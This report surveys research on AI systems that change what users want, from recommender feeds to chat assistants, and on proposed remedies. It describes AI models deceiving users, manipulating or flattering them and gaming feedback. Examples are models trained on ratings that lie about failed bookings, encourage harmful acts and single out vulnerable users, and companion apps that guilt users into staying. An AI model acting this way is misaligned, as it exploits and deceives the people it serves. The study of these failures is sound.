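Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya has broad, mild tastes and clicks on 30% of the videos in her feed, however well the system picks them. People with a passion for celebrity quarrels click on 60% of theirs. The system could give Maya the same passion by showing her 20 videos of quarrels, but she would click on only 2 of those, compared with 6 if it had served her existing tastes. After about 33 videos, changing her tastes would have produced more clicks overall, and over 100 videos it would produce 50 instead of 30.

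Some users are worth more than others partly because they are more predictable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of a more emotional user, whose clicks may be easier to predict. In their 2022 study of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues add that a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that strong preferences can produce more engagement than weak ones.

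This can happen without anyone intending it. If reinforcement learning scores a system by total clicks over 100 videos, a sequence that happens to begin with many quarrels will score well, and training will reinforce it. Training can exploit the way Maya's tastes respond to what she watches, just as it can exploit any other regularity, such as the hour she usually goes online.

The system has an influence incentive because it scores better by changing the user than by leaving her as she is. A system that predicts only the next click does not have this incentive, because later clicks do not count towards its score, although it may still change her by accident.

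### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) formalises the argument. The paper starts from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that gives every step a number. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Because the model has only one reward function, it cannot represent a person who comes to judge things differently.

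Their version adds a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which covers his preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how he evaluates what the system does. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

In their main example, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI can push conspiracy content, which makes him a theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates a push at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a theorist, he rates a push at +100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose we score each step by the values Bob holds when the AI acts, and he starts in his natural state.

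| Number of steps | Total if the AI leaves Bob alone | Total if the AI pushes every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first time the system pushes conspiracy theories on Bob, it scores very badly because he hates them. But the push also makes him want more, so every later push earns +100. Over more than two steps, the optimal policy is therefore always to push.

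The result does not depend much on the numbers. Changing a person usually lowers the system's score at first and then raises it a little on every later step. The later gains will outweigh the initial loss if they do not shrink to nothing and the horizon (the number of steps over which the system adds up its score) is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences and no way back to the original one. In Bob's case, the first push scores 110 points less than doing nothing and each later one scores 90 points more, so pushing has the higher total from the third step.

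Adding up the column assumes that points from one Bob can make up for points that another Bob took away, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense. A defender of the total could say that Bob suffered a small loss for a lasting gain, as people do at the dentist. But dental patients generally agree that the suffering was worth it, whereas natural Bob never does. The defender might reply that if natural Bob minded that much, he should have scored the first push lower than −100, in proportion to how long he would spend as a theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that the other Bob could then raise his own score to win the vote back, and the rescoring would never end.

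### Scoring by the preferences Bob started with

An obvious fix is to score every step by Bob's initial preferences. The system then gets no credit for satisfying preferences it has changed, so it seems to have no reason to change them. This works in the example above, where the best policy is now to leave Bob alone.

It works less well if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts. The system then scores best by pushing him towards conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow lost interest, it would score best by pushing him back, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept his preferences the same, he will sincerely give the same answer. They also imagine a therapy chatbot fitted to a patient's preferences at the first session. If the patient began by endorsing unhealthy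 patterns of thought, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them.

A system that optimises for a person's initial preferences can also gain by changing that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he scores every step at −10.

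### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system when what its user wants can change. They conclude that each one either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use.

| Objective | How it scores the system | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | It is best to push Bob |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences the person ends up with | It is best to push Bob even over a single step |
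| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences the person began with | It can lock people in, and it makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on improving those preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
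| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by current preferences | It favours clickbait, and the system cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and the system may still move people away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Allows a policy only if every version of the person that could arise would judge it at least as good as doing nothing | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |

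Existing products correspond only loosely to rows of this table. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. An assistant whose raters judge finished answers is more like final reward, because the answer may already have persuaded them by the time they judge it. Both comparisons need simplifying assumptions. The two-state examples show that each of these failures can happen even when the designer knows the person's preferences perfectly and cares only about his welfare, but they cannot show how often.

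Another of the paper's examples makes it hard to accept that the safest course is to avoid influencing people at all, even though the table might suggest this. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she scores it at +100 and is glad to be nudged even at times when she is tired. The numbers are all the same as in Bob's case, yet many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would want the trainer to get Diana off the couch.

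If they are right about both cases, no formula that sees only the numbers can be right about both. It has to push both people or neither. (Carroll and colleagues are themselves unsure about the trainer, since it might be paternalistic to keep nagging somebody who wants to be left in peace.)

One could object that the example works only because it leaves out relevant facts. Diana presumably installed the trainer because she wanted to exercise more, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Diana is like Ricardo, who had told his news site in advance what to aim for. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could ever collect all the relevant facts of this kind. They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a preference about moving from one set of preferences to another. Diana's case is therefore strong evidence against scoring rules that ignore such preferences,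 but weaker evidence that no richer rule could work.

### Estimating preference shifts before release

The earlier study, from 2022, was more practical. Carroll and colleagues asked how a company could find out what a new recommender system would do to people's preferences before releasing it. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect records of the lists that past systems showed to users and the items that the users picked.
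2. Train a model to estimate each user's current preferences from this record. Nobody can observe the preferences, so the model learns by predicting the next pick. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to picks.
3. Let the model stand in for the user. The new system composes a list, the model picks from it, and the pick goes into the record for the next round.
4. Repeat this for many simulated users and see where their preferences end up.

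The company then needs to decide which changes in users' preferences are bad. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspect, so they avoid having to define good changes. One safe shift is no change. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen items, which they call the natural shift and use as a stand-in for having no recommender system.

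The test used simulated users, who began with similar tastes and whose tastes drifted towards what they expected the feed to offer. Users in two regions of the space of possible tastes chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement by moving people there. A system that maximised engagement over a long horizon drove nearly everyone into one small region. A short-sighted system had a similar but weaker effect. When the feed showed random items, tastes stayed more varied and drifted the opposite way.

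Each score below is the sum of three judgements of the items users picked. The first uses the preferences users had at the time, the second their initial preferences, and the third the preferences they would have had after the natural shift. The penalised system trained on all three together, with a long horizon.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
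| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

By the sum, the long-horizon system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. The long-horizon system scored best in the first column, the only one an ordinary engagement metric would measure, but its picks had slightly negative value when judged by its users' initial preferences.

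The penalised system's win is not very surprising, because Carroll and colleagues graded the systems on the same sum they had trained it to maximise. The more informative result is that it got about 30% less engagement than the long-horizon system. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably consider it significant.

In practice, a company would also have to rely on estimates of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the unpenalised system with their learned model of users in place of the simulated users, the system's estimated score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the systems correctly but made the worse one look much safer than it was.

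### Remedies and their costs

**Shorter horizons.** If the system counts only the next step or two, it no longer gains by pushing Bob. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes many steps to carry out. However, the system then ignores the long-term harms of influence as well as the gains. A clickbait headline gets a click today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the whole feed, and a system with a short horizon will choose it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

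Short-sighted systems are also less capable. A language tutor optimised only for the next exercise would never set a hard one. It can be difficult to tell whether a system is short-sighted. If a company trains its feed on single clicks but keeps whichever version brings the most people back after a month, its choice of version still optimises the feed for long-term effects.

**Removing the reward for influence.** *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* suggests rewarding a feed for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks she actually makes. The system then has no direct incentive to change her opinions, provided that the predictions leave out the effects of any such change, but it may still change them as a side effect. If Maya comes to love gardening for reasons of her own, the system will also keep choosing videos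 to suit her earlier tastes.

Penalising unsafe shifts reduces engagement, as the simulation showed, and requires a definition of "safe". Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the idea promising but the execution lacking. They object to treating the effect of random recommendations as natural. Their main objection is that a penalty cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing a whole cuisine. If a system gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms, it would be changing his preferences in a way he would welcome.

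Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system has to learn people's second-order desires, including their preferences about how their tastes change. Franklin and colleagues think people have good reason to prefer non-manipulative processes that help them pursue goals they already have.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item will change a user and ask for consent before showing it. Film ratings are somewhat similar, but they warn people about a film's content rather than its effect on them. A system could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who learned that her feed had classified her as a lover of 1970s musicals could tell it that she had only been curious.

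This seems the most attractive remedy, because it would treat Bob and Diana differently for the right reason. But it needs predictions about individuals that may be beyond any current system, and few users would want a consent form before every video. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could first influence people's second-order desires and then get their consent honestly, though they do not know how easy that would be.

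Asking people also doesn't settle which of their answers should count. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Her first instruction is the kind of preference this remedy relies on. But Franklin and colleagues think a weak second-order desire should not override a strong ordinary one, so the assistant would still have to judge how strong each desire was.

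### Language models trained on simulated ratings

The same incentive arises when a developer trains an assistant on its users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model even by 2024 standards. Llama talked to users simulated by another language model, and the researchers used the best and worst ratings to update Llama. They repeated this over several rounds in four kinds of conversation.

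- In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users who asked for a booking could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to put people off the trip.
- Some users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a first cigarette. If they did it, they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
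- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, developed the same behaviour.

Only the third case closely resembles Bob's. The would-be smoker has no settled want until the chatbot helps produce one, and the chatbot then gets good ratings from the person it has changed. In the therapy and politics cases, the chatbot flatters wants and opinions that people already had, and in the booking case it mostly lies. But Williams and colleagues call the third case unrealistic, because the harmful choice led so reliably to a pleasant experience.

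Their most worrying result came from another version of the therapy conversations, in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the background information it was given about each user. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to spot, but report that the result does not depend on that description.

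A company that looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before training.

The researchers' safeguards had mixed results. They added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, which barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking case, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but more often talked users out of travelling, which is harder to catch.

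Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, which would have been expensive and, with drug users in therapy, hard to justify. They instead cite concurrent work by Wen and others, in which training on people's ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 showed a similar pressure in a released product. Both cases support the claim that ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, but neither involves a lasting change in what people want.

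### What deployed systems have and have not shown

Most of the evidence for influence incentives comes from simulations in which researchers decided how the simulated people would change. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they say not every real setting will be like this. In another simulation, by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a simple learning system polarised its users if exposure to opposing views made them more extreme. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built on their work by deliberately training systems to move users' political beliefs. He warns that his results do not prove anyone is doing this, or even that existing systems could.

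Such warnings are often overlooked. CITRIS, a University of California research centre, said the 2022 study had revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" their users' preferences, beliefs and moods, although the systems in the study had never interacted with a real user.

A simulation can still show that influence does not require a malicious designer, and under what conditions the incentive appears. At least one of these conditions holds in practice, since YouTube, Meta and others have used reinforcement learning in recommender systems, sometimes to increase long-term engagement. There is also good evidence, such as the seven-week experiment on X, that deployed feeds change people.

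None of these studies shows the causal link in the safety argument's second premise, that a deployed system changes what people want because the change raises its score. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) explains how feeds can have the same effects without that incentive. In its experiment, people preferred items near the top of a list and clicked on items that fit their politics, and those with more extreme views engaged more actively. A ranking that rewards engagement will therefore move extreme items up, where moderate people see them and click on them. This can happen without any part of the system learning how to change people. By the paper's own account, its controlled set-up is less realistic than a field study. The experiment also measures what people consume, which may change while their wants stay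 the same.

People also adapt to a platform on their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* attributes many of social media's faults to the combination of design and human behaviour. American politicians, for example, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. If Maya and her feed both become angrier, the ranking system may only have rewarded politicians for uncivil posts, which they then learned to write more often.

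A company should be able to test for the incentive directly. A system that changes people for later gain gives something up at first, as in Bob's −100 or the 18 quarrels that Maya did not click on. So the company could check whether its long-horizon system shows people items that they are less likely to click on than the alternatives, and whether those items make the same people click more some weeks later. It would also need to ask users about their tastes before and after, and compare them with users of a short-sighted system. Systems also show people items they are unlikely to click on just to find out what they like. But a system that was only exploring should do this less as it learns a user's tastes, whereas one that was changing her would continue for as long as this kept increasing her later clicks.

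## How AI assistants shape what users ask for

An AI assistant can influence a user's request as well as answer it. A video feed has to infer what Maya wants from her clicks, but she can tell an assistant that she sleeps badly and wants to sleep better. This ought to make steering easier to catch, because anyone can compare the answer with the request. But people often start with only a partial idea of what they want, and the conversation helps settle the rest. "I sleep badly" can turn into a wish for thicker curtains, a wrist tracker, a prescription or someone to talk to at midnight.

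El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give three reasons to think that AI persuasion poses a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach to whatever the user has just typed. It can influence someone over a long exchange in steps too small to notice. And there are far too many conversations for people to review. These are reasons to expect an effect, but they don't show that one has occurred.

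### Before the question

Suppose Maya types "how can I sleep" and the text box suggests "better with magnesium". She had no opinion about magnesium, but she taps the suggestion because tapping is easier than typing. If the answer is encouraging, she may now want the tablets. The suggestion hardly feels like advice, because it appears as her own question. It also leaves a misleading record, since the company's logs now show that she asked about magnesium, and a system that learns from them will count it among her interests.

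Search engines have completed users' queries for years, and chat assistants commonly show sample prompts on an empty screen. An unrequested briefing doesn't require the user to type anything. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that researches topics from a user's past chats overnight and presents the results as cards in the morning. Pulse is milder than an endless feed because it stops after a limited number of cards. It still gives people a reason to open ChatGPT before they have thought of a question, much like the cue in Eyal's habit cycle.

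The best-known experiment on suggested text concerns writing rather than asking. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants argued for that side more than people who wrote alone, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions leaned the same way. But the survey came straight after the writing and asked about opinions, so we can't tell from it whether a suggested prompt would leave Maya wanting magnesium a week later, or whether she would have come across it anyway.

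### In the answer

An answer that names three remedies makes those three much easier to want than any it leaves out. Harris made the same point about menus, but it applies more strongly to assistants, because a feed or a page of search results has more items further down and a written answer does not.

The order of the options may matter too. In experiments with search engines, Epstein and Robertson (2015) changed which results came first and shifted the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The effect could well be smaller in a chat, because people read a short answer to the end more often than a page of links.

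Framing can change a person's choice even when every statement is true. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, imagines ordering dinner through an app in a hurry. Left alone, he would pick fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and an hour's thought wouldn't change his choice. But the app displays a large sign about what is most popular today. He worries that he is missing something and orders that instead, although popularity is not a reason he would stand by on reflection.

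Koralus also warns against assuming that such tricks always work. Researchers find it hard to produce reliable framing effects, and some effects shrink with experience, such as the tendency to overvalue things one already owns. He cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. These findings are a good reason to doubt dramatic claims about wording but a weaker reason to dismiss concerns about assistants, because a nudge usually shows everybody the same words, while an assistant can choose different words for each person. Koralus thinks this would also make the influence harder to challenge, since users who see different frames have no shared experience to complain about.

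An AI assistant can create a want by flattering a user's passing thought. Suppose Maya mentions that she might sell lavender pillows one day. An unenthusiastic reply would probably end the matter. If the assistant instead calls it a brilliant idea that fills a real gap in the market, she may return the next day for help with a logo, and the flattery will have created demand for the assistant's own help.

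The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case in a released product. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased it in general. OpenAI's account does not cover what users did as a result. Some presumably started projects or ended relationships that week because the chatbot encouraged them, but no count has been published.

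### Verdicts and scripts in real conversations

The largest study of what people actually ask assistants to decide for them comes partly from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations in place of people. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. The models looked for three dangers:

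- The user could come away with false beliefs.
- The user hands over a value judgement, for instance by asking whether she is a good person.
- The user hands over an action that depends on her values, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, the assistant called users' partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave them, or wrote users' romantic messages in full, including emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending.

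The second danger is the closest to a changed want, and Sharma and colleagues detected no cases in 1.5 million conversations where the distortion had actually happened. Their method could have missed such cases, because it relied on what users wrote in the same conversation, typically some expression of regret. A person whose wants had changed without resistance would have no regret to express, and a person who felt it a month later would probably not return to the old chat. In 0.018% of conversations, the method did detect people who had sent a message drafted by Claude and wished they hadn't, with typical comments such as "It wasn't me."

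In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with at least a moderate risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average in conversations where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. This is roughly what we would expect from the safety argument's fourth premise, because users approve until they notice the problem.

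The ratings are an imperfect test, though, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The earlier experiment, in which people slightly preferred the less sycophantic model, did make that comparison. Both results may hold if people like getting a firm verdict when they ask for one but do not much care for compliments.

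Sharma and colleagues also tested a scoring model similar to those developers use in training. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts that invited risky replies, and its choices were risky about as often as random picks. Training with such a model would not fix the problem, but it would probably not make it much worse, whereas training on raw thumbs-up ratings might.

### Offers and teasers

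After answering, an assistant may offer a next step. Some offers are clearly useful, and Maya may be glad if the assistant offers to turn its advice into a bedtime schedule. Others are teasers, which hold something back. ChatGPT users collected many examples in March 2026. MediaCat UK reports that one answer about a shaggy haircut ended by mentioning one specific mistake that can ruin it, "especially for your hair type".

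elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* quotes a user who kept resending the same message to learn the "one trick" ChatGPT had promised, and got a different trick each time. Another user found that in long conversations the teasers pointed to things they had already discussed with ChatGPT. So there was often no particular secret behind the teaser, which made people curious about something ChatGPT had not yet made up.

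*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports that asking ChatGPT about raking a yard still produced teasers on 16 March, but not on the 17th. The teasers had apparently begun in several models on the ChatGPT website at once, which fits the theory that somebody had changed the system prompt. That theory does not explain everything. In September 2025, Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* described how ChatGPT had offered a writer for the *Atlantic* one headache remedy after another, each supposedly quicker than the last. Many users suspected that OpenAI wanted longer conversations because it was about to introduce advertising. OpenAI did not reply to a newspaper's questions, and the suspicion remains unconfirmed.

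The best evidence that teasers work comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye, using 200 farewells for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps do not have to behave this way.

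The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, though the apps' replies were genuine. The audit does not show that any company asked for clingy replies. On some apps the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a dramatic character may cling to people because characters in fiction do.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The researchers randomized how the chatbot replied to the goodbye. Participants could then leave immediately or continue for up to ten more minutes.

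| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| The chatbot needs the user and begs her to stay | 42 | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| The user has not given an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| The chatbot acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

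The reply that most resembles a ChatGPT teaser was the most effective, and it worked by arousing curiosity. Anger also led people to write more, mainly to complain or to correct the chatbot. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect.

The chatbot created a curiosity about the "one more thing" that only it could satisfy, so this is demand generation, shown in an experiment with a randomised control group. The effect lasted about a minute and a half. Nothing in the experiment suggests that people wanted the chatbot more the next day, and in another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using an app, especially if the language was needy or coercive. The extra messages are also a poor sign of interest. When the researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, they found that about three-quarters of the people had repeated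 that they were leaving, and many were only being polite.

### Memory and attachment

De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot had talked with its users for only 15 minutes. An assistant with a memory can use much more information about a user. It can ask Maya next week how the lavender pillows are going, and so keep her interested in a plan that she might have dropped. Its memory also makes it harder to replace, because a rival would start with no information about her.

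The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes a joke in which TikTok users told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app. ChatGPT wrote them goodbyes from the dates, events and small habits it had stored in memory. One goodbye mentioned roughly 900 uses of the word "CHAT". A creator captioned her video "How could I ever delete this app????", though she later explained that it was a TikTok trend. Because people post the most touching replies, the trend is weak evidence of how ChatGPT usually responds, and even weaker evidence of whether anybody kept the app because of a goodbye.

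Most personalisation is more mundane and often welcome. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on a standard set of tasks, and notes that users would no longer have to explain themselves repeatedly. It recommends that systems discover preferences by presenting options, asking questions and observing how people respond, including how engaged they are. With this method, it is hard to distinguish a preference the system discovered from one it created. If an assistant suggests a sleep tracker on three different evenings and a user accepts on the third, it may have discovered what the user likes or merely worn them down. The paper accepts that manipulation and locking in old values are real risks, and argues that limits on personalisation can contain them.

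An assistant's memory creates demand most directly when users become attached to the assistant. One old way to create attachment is to give the user something to look after. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) cites the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy that died if neglected, and the sociologist Sherry Turkle's remark that such objects push people's "evolutionary buttons". *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) found that AI companions use the same technique. The study interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions claimed to need care, escalated the relationship on their own initiative, and kept coaxing people to continue. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Because the study had only 16 volunteers, mostly from online forums, it can show that these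 things happen but not how often.

Ordinary assistants also attract attachment, sometimes without being designed to. Sharma and colleagues describe Claude users who kept "memory files" so that their partner's personality would carry over between sessions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. They clearly wanted that particular model, but their protests don't show whether its flattery had made them want it or they simply found it better company.

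People can use chatbots heavily without feeling attached to them. Cohen's *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* reports on a University of British Columbia study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were addicted to chatbots or might become so. One group described role-play and another an emotional bond, but a third could not stop asking questions because they always had another prompt to try. These people chose to post because they were worried, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is. AI chatbot addiction is also not a clinical diagnosis.

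None of this evidence fully establishes what causes lasting wants. The forum posts and interviews describe strong wants without showing what caused them, and the farewell experiment shows a cause but follows people for only a few minutes. The 2025 experiments with neural steering vectors come closest, since they linked a system's personality to demand for future companionship. To measure subtler influences, such as naming one remedy and omitting another, a company would have to vary its assistant's answers at random and ask people weeks later what they wanted, which it could do quite easily.

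### The intention economy

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), the Cambridge researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn argue that these influences could become a market, and that companies that now compete for people's attention will go on to compete for their intentions. (The writer Doc Searls had used "intention economy" for nearly the opposite, a market in which customers announce what they want and sellers compete to provide it.) The argument has roughly four steps.

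1. People tell a conversational system about their plans, moods and doubts in far more detail than their clicks reveal.
2. A language model can use this to infer what someone intends to do, perhaps before she has fully decided.
3. The same system can nudge the intention one way or another, in a tone that suits her.
4. Its owner can sell access to the intention, for example by letting businesses bid for it while the conversation is still going on.

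In one illustration, an assistant remarks that the user has been feeling overworked and offers to book the cinema ticket they had talked about. The user may be pleased to get the ticket, but perhaps she had only half intended to go out, and a cinema chain may have paid for the reminder.

The first step is hard to dispute. For the second, Chaudhary and Penn cite technical work such as Meta's Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy partly by inferring what other players intend, and Apple's tools for predicting which action in an app a person will want next. They also quote companies' public statements. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI asked for data that "expresses human intention". It was asking for long pieces of writing and conversations rather than disconnected snippets, though the phrase sounds sinister out of context. An assistant that could not infer intentions would be useless,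 so companies' work on this is not evidence that they plan to sell the results.

The experiments on writing and farewells give the third step some support, though the effects they found were real but mostly brief. The fourth step is a forecast. Advertisers have bid for decades on intentions that people state in searches such as "insomnia", and paid recommendations have now reached assistants too. Selling an intention that the user has not yet formed would be new, and Chaudhary and Penn do not document a case of it. They identify a plausible incentive and say that the market they describe is at its beginning.

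### Advice about what to want

An assistant should sometimes go beyond what people ask for, because people often cannot say what they want. A patient who complains of tiredness may need a doctor to ask whether he snores, and may leave wanting a sleep test he had never heard of. An assistant that refused to raise anything new could never give Reply B. Many people also seek out persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues note of weight management and educational coaching. OpenAI regards growing demand as a sign of success, reasoning that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more for them. This reasoning holds for a good doctor or teacher.

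Koralus accepts that people will need help from AI assistants, because he thinks modern life presents more choices than anyone can handle alone and people who refuse help risk becoming ineffective. But those who accept it risk living by what he calls "autocomplete for life". The danger is greater because people partly discover their values by making decisions. An assistant that takes part in every decision can therefore shape the standards its users apply to later ones, including whether to keep using it.

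Koralus proposes that assistants should prompt inquiry instead of nudging people towards a choice. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the main questions about a subject but lets her reach a different conclusion from the tutor's own. He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", which means holding a judgement that would survive whatever relevant questions one might consider. He argues that a view changed by such questions still belongs to the person who holds it, no matter who raised them. For Maya, such an assistant might ask when she last slept well and what has changed since, or whether she wants more hours of sleep or just to feel less tired. If she still wants the sleep app after considering these questions, the want is more her own than if the app had merely come first on a list.

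Koralus acknowledges that questions can also manipulate, and gives "have you seen what's most popular today?" as an example. He therefore requires that the system aim at the truth, that users control it, and that their deliberations stay private. But even an honest tutor chooses what to ask, and Koralus concedes that it will tend to ask the questions that its own view answers best. An assistant whose owner had an interest in an app could steer users toward it by choosing fair questions that the app answers.

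The proposal also comes without an experiment to test it, and users may not like it. Nearly everyone who handed over a value judgement in the Claude conversations had asked for a verdict. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have a settled and reasonable wish to defer. For example, a woman who cannot sleep may just want to be told to stop drinking coffee after lunch.

Questions also keep people talking. The AI companions Chen and Hiniker describe kept their users by endlessly coaxing them to continue the conversation, and a measure of engagement would count a Socratic tutor's questions the same way. One difference is that the tutor's questions should end. Koralus thinks that a person enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to wonder whether there are better friends at another table. By the same reasoning, a good adviser would stop asking Maya questions once she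 has a sensible plan for her sleep.

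## Advertising inside AI conversations

If Maya searches the web for a mattress, the sponsored results are labelled and she can scroll past them, although many people do not recognise them as advertisements. If an assistant recommends a mattress because the maker has paid, she cannot separate the advertisement from the rest of the answer. The payment could have affected how the assistant interpreted her question, which mattresses it mentioned, how it described each one and how it answered her doubts about the price. She also cannot see which mattresses it left out.

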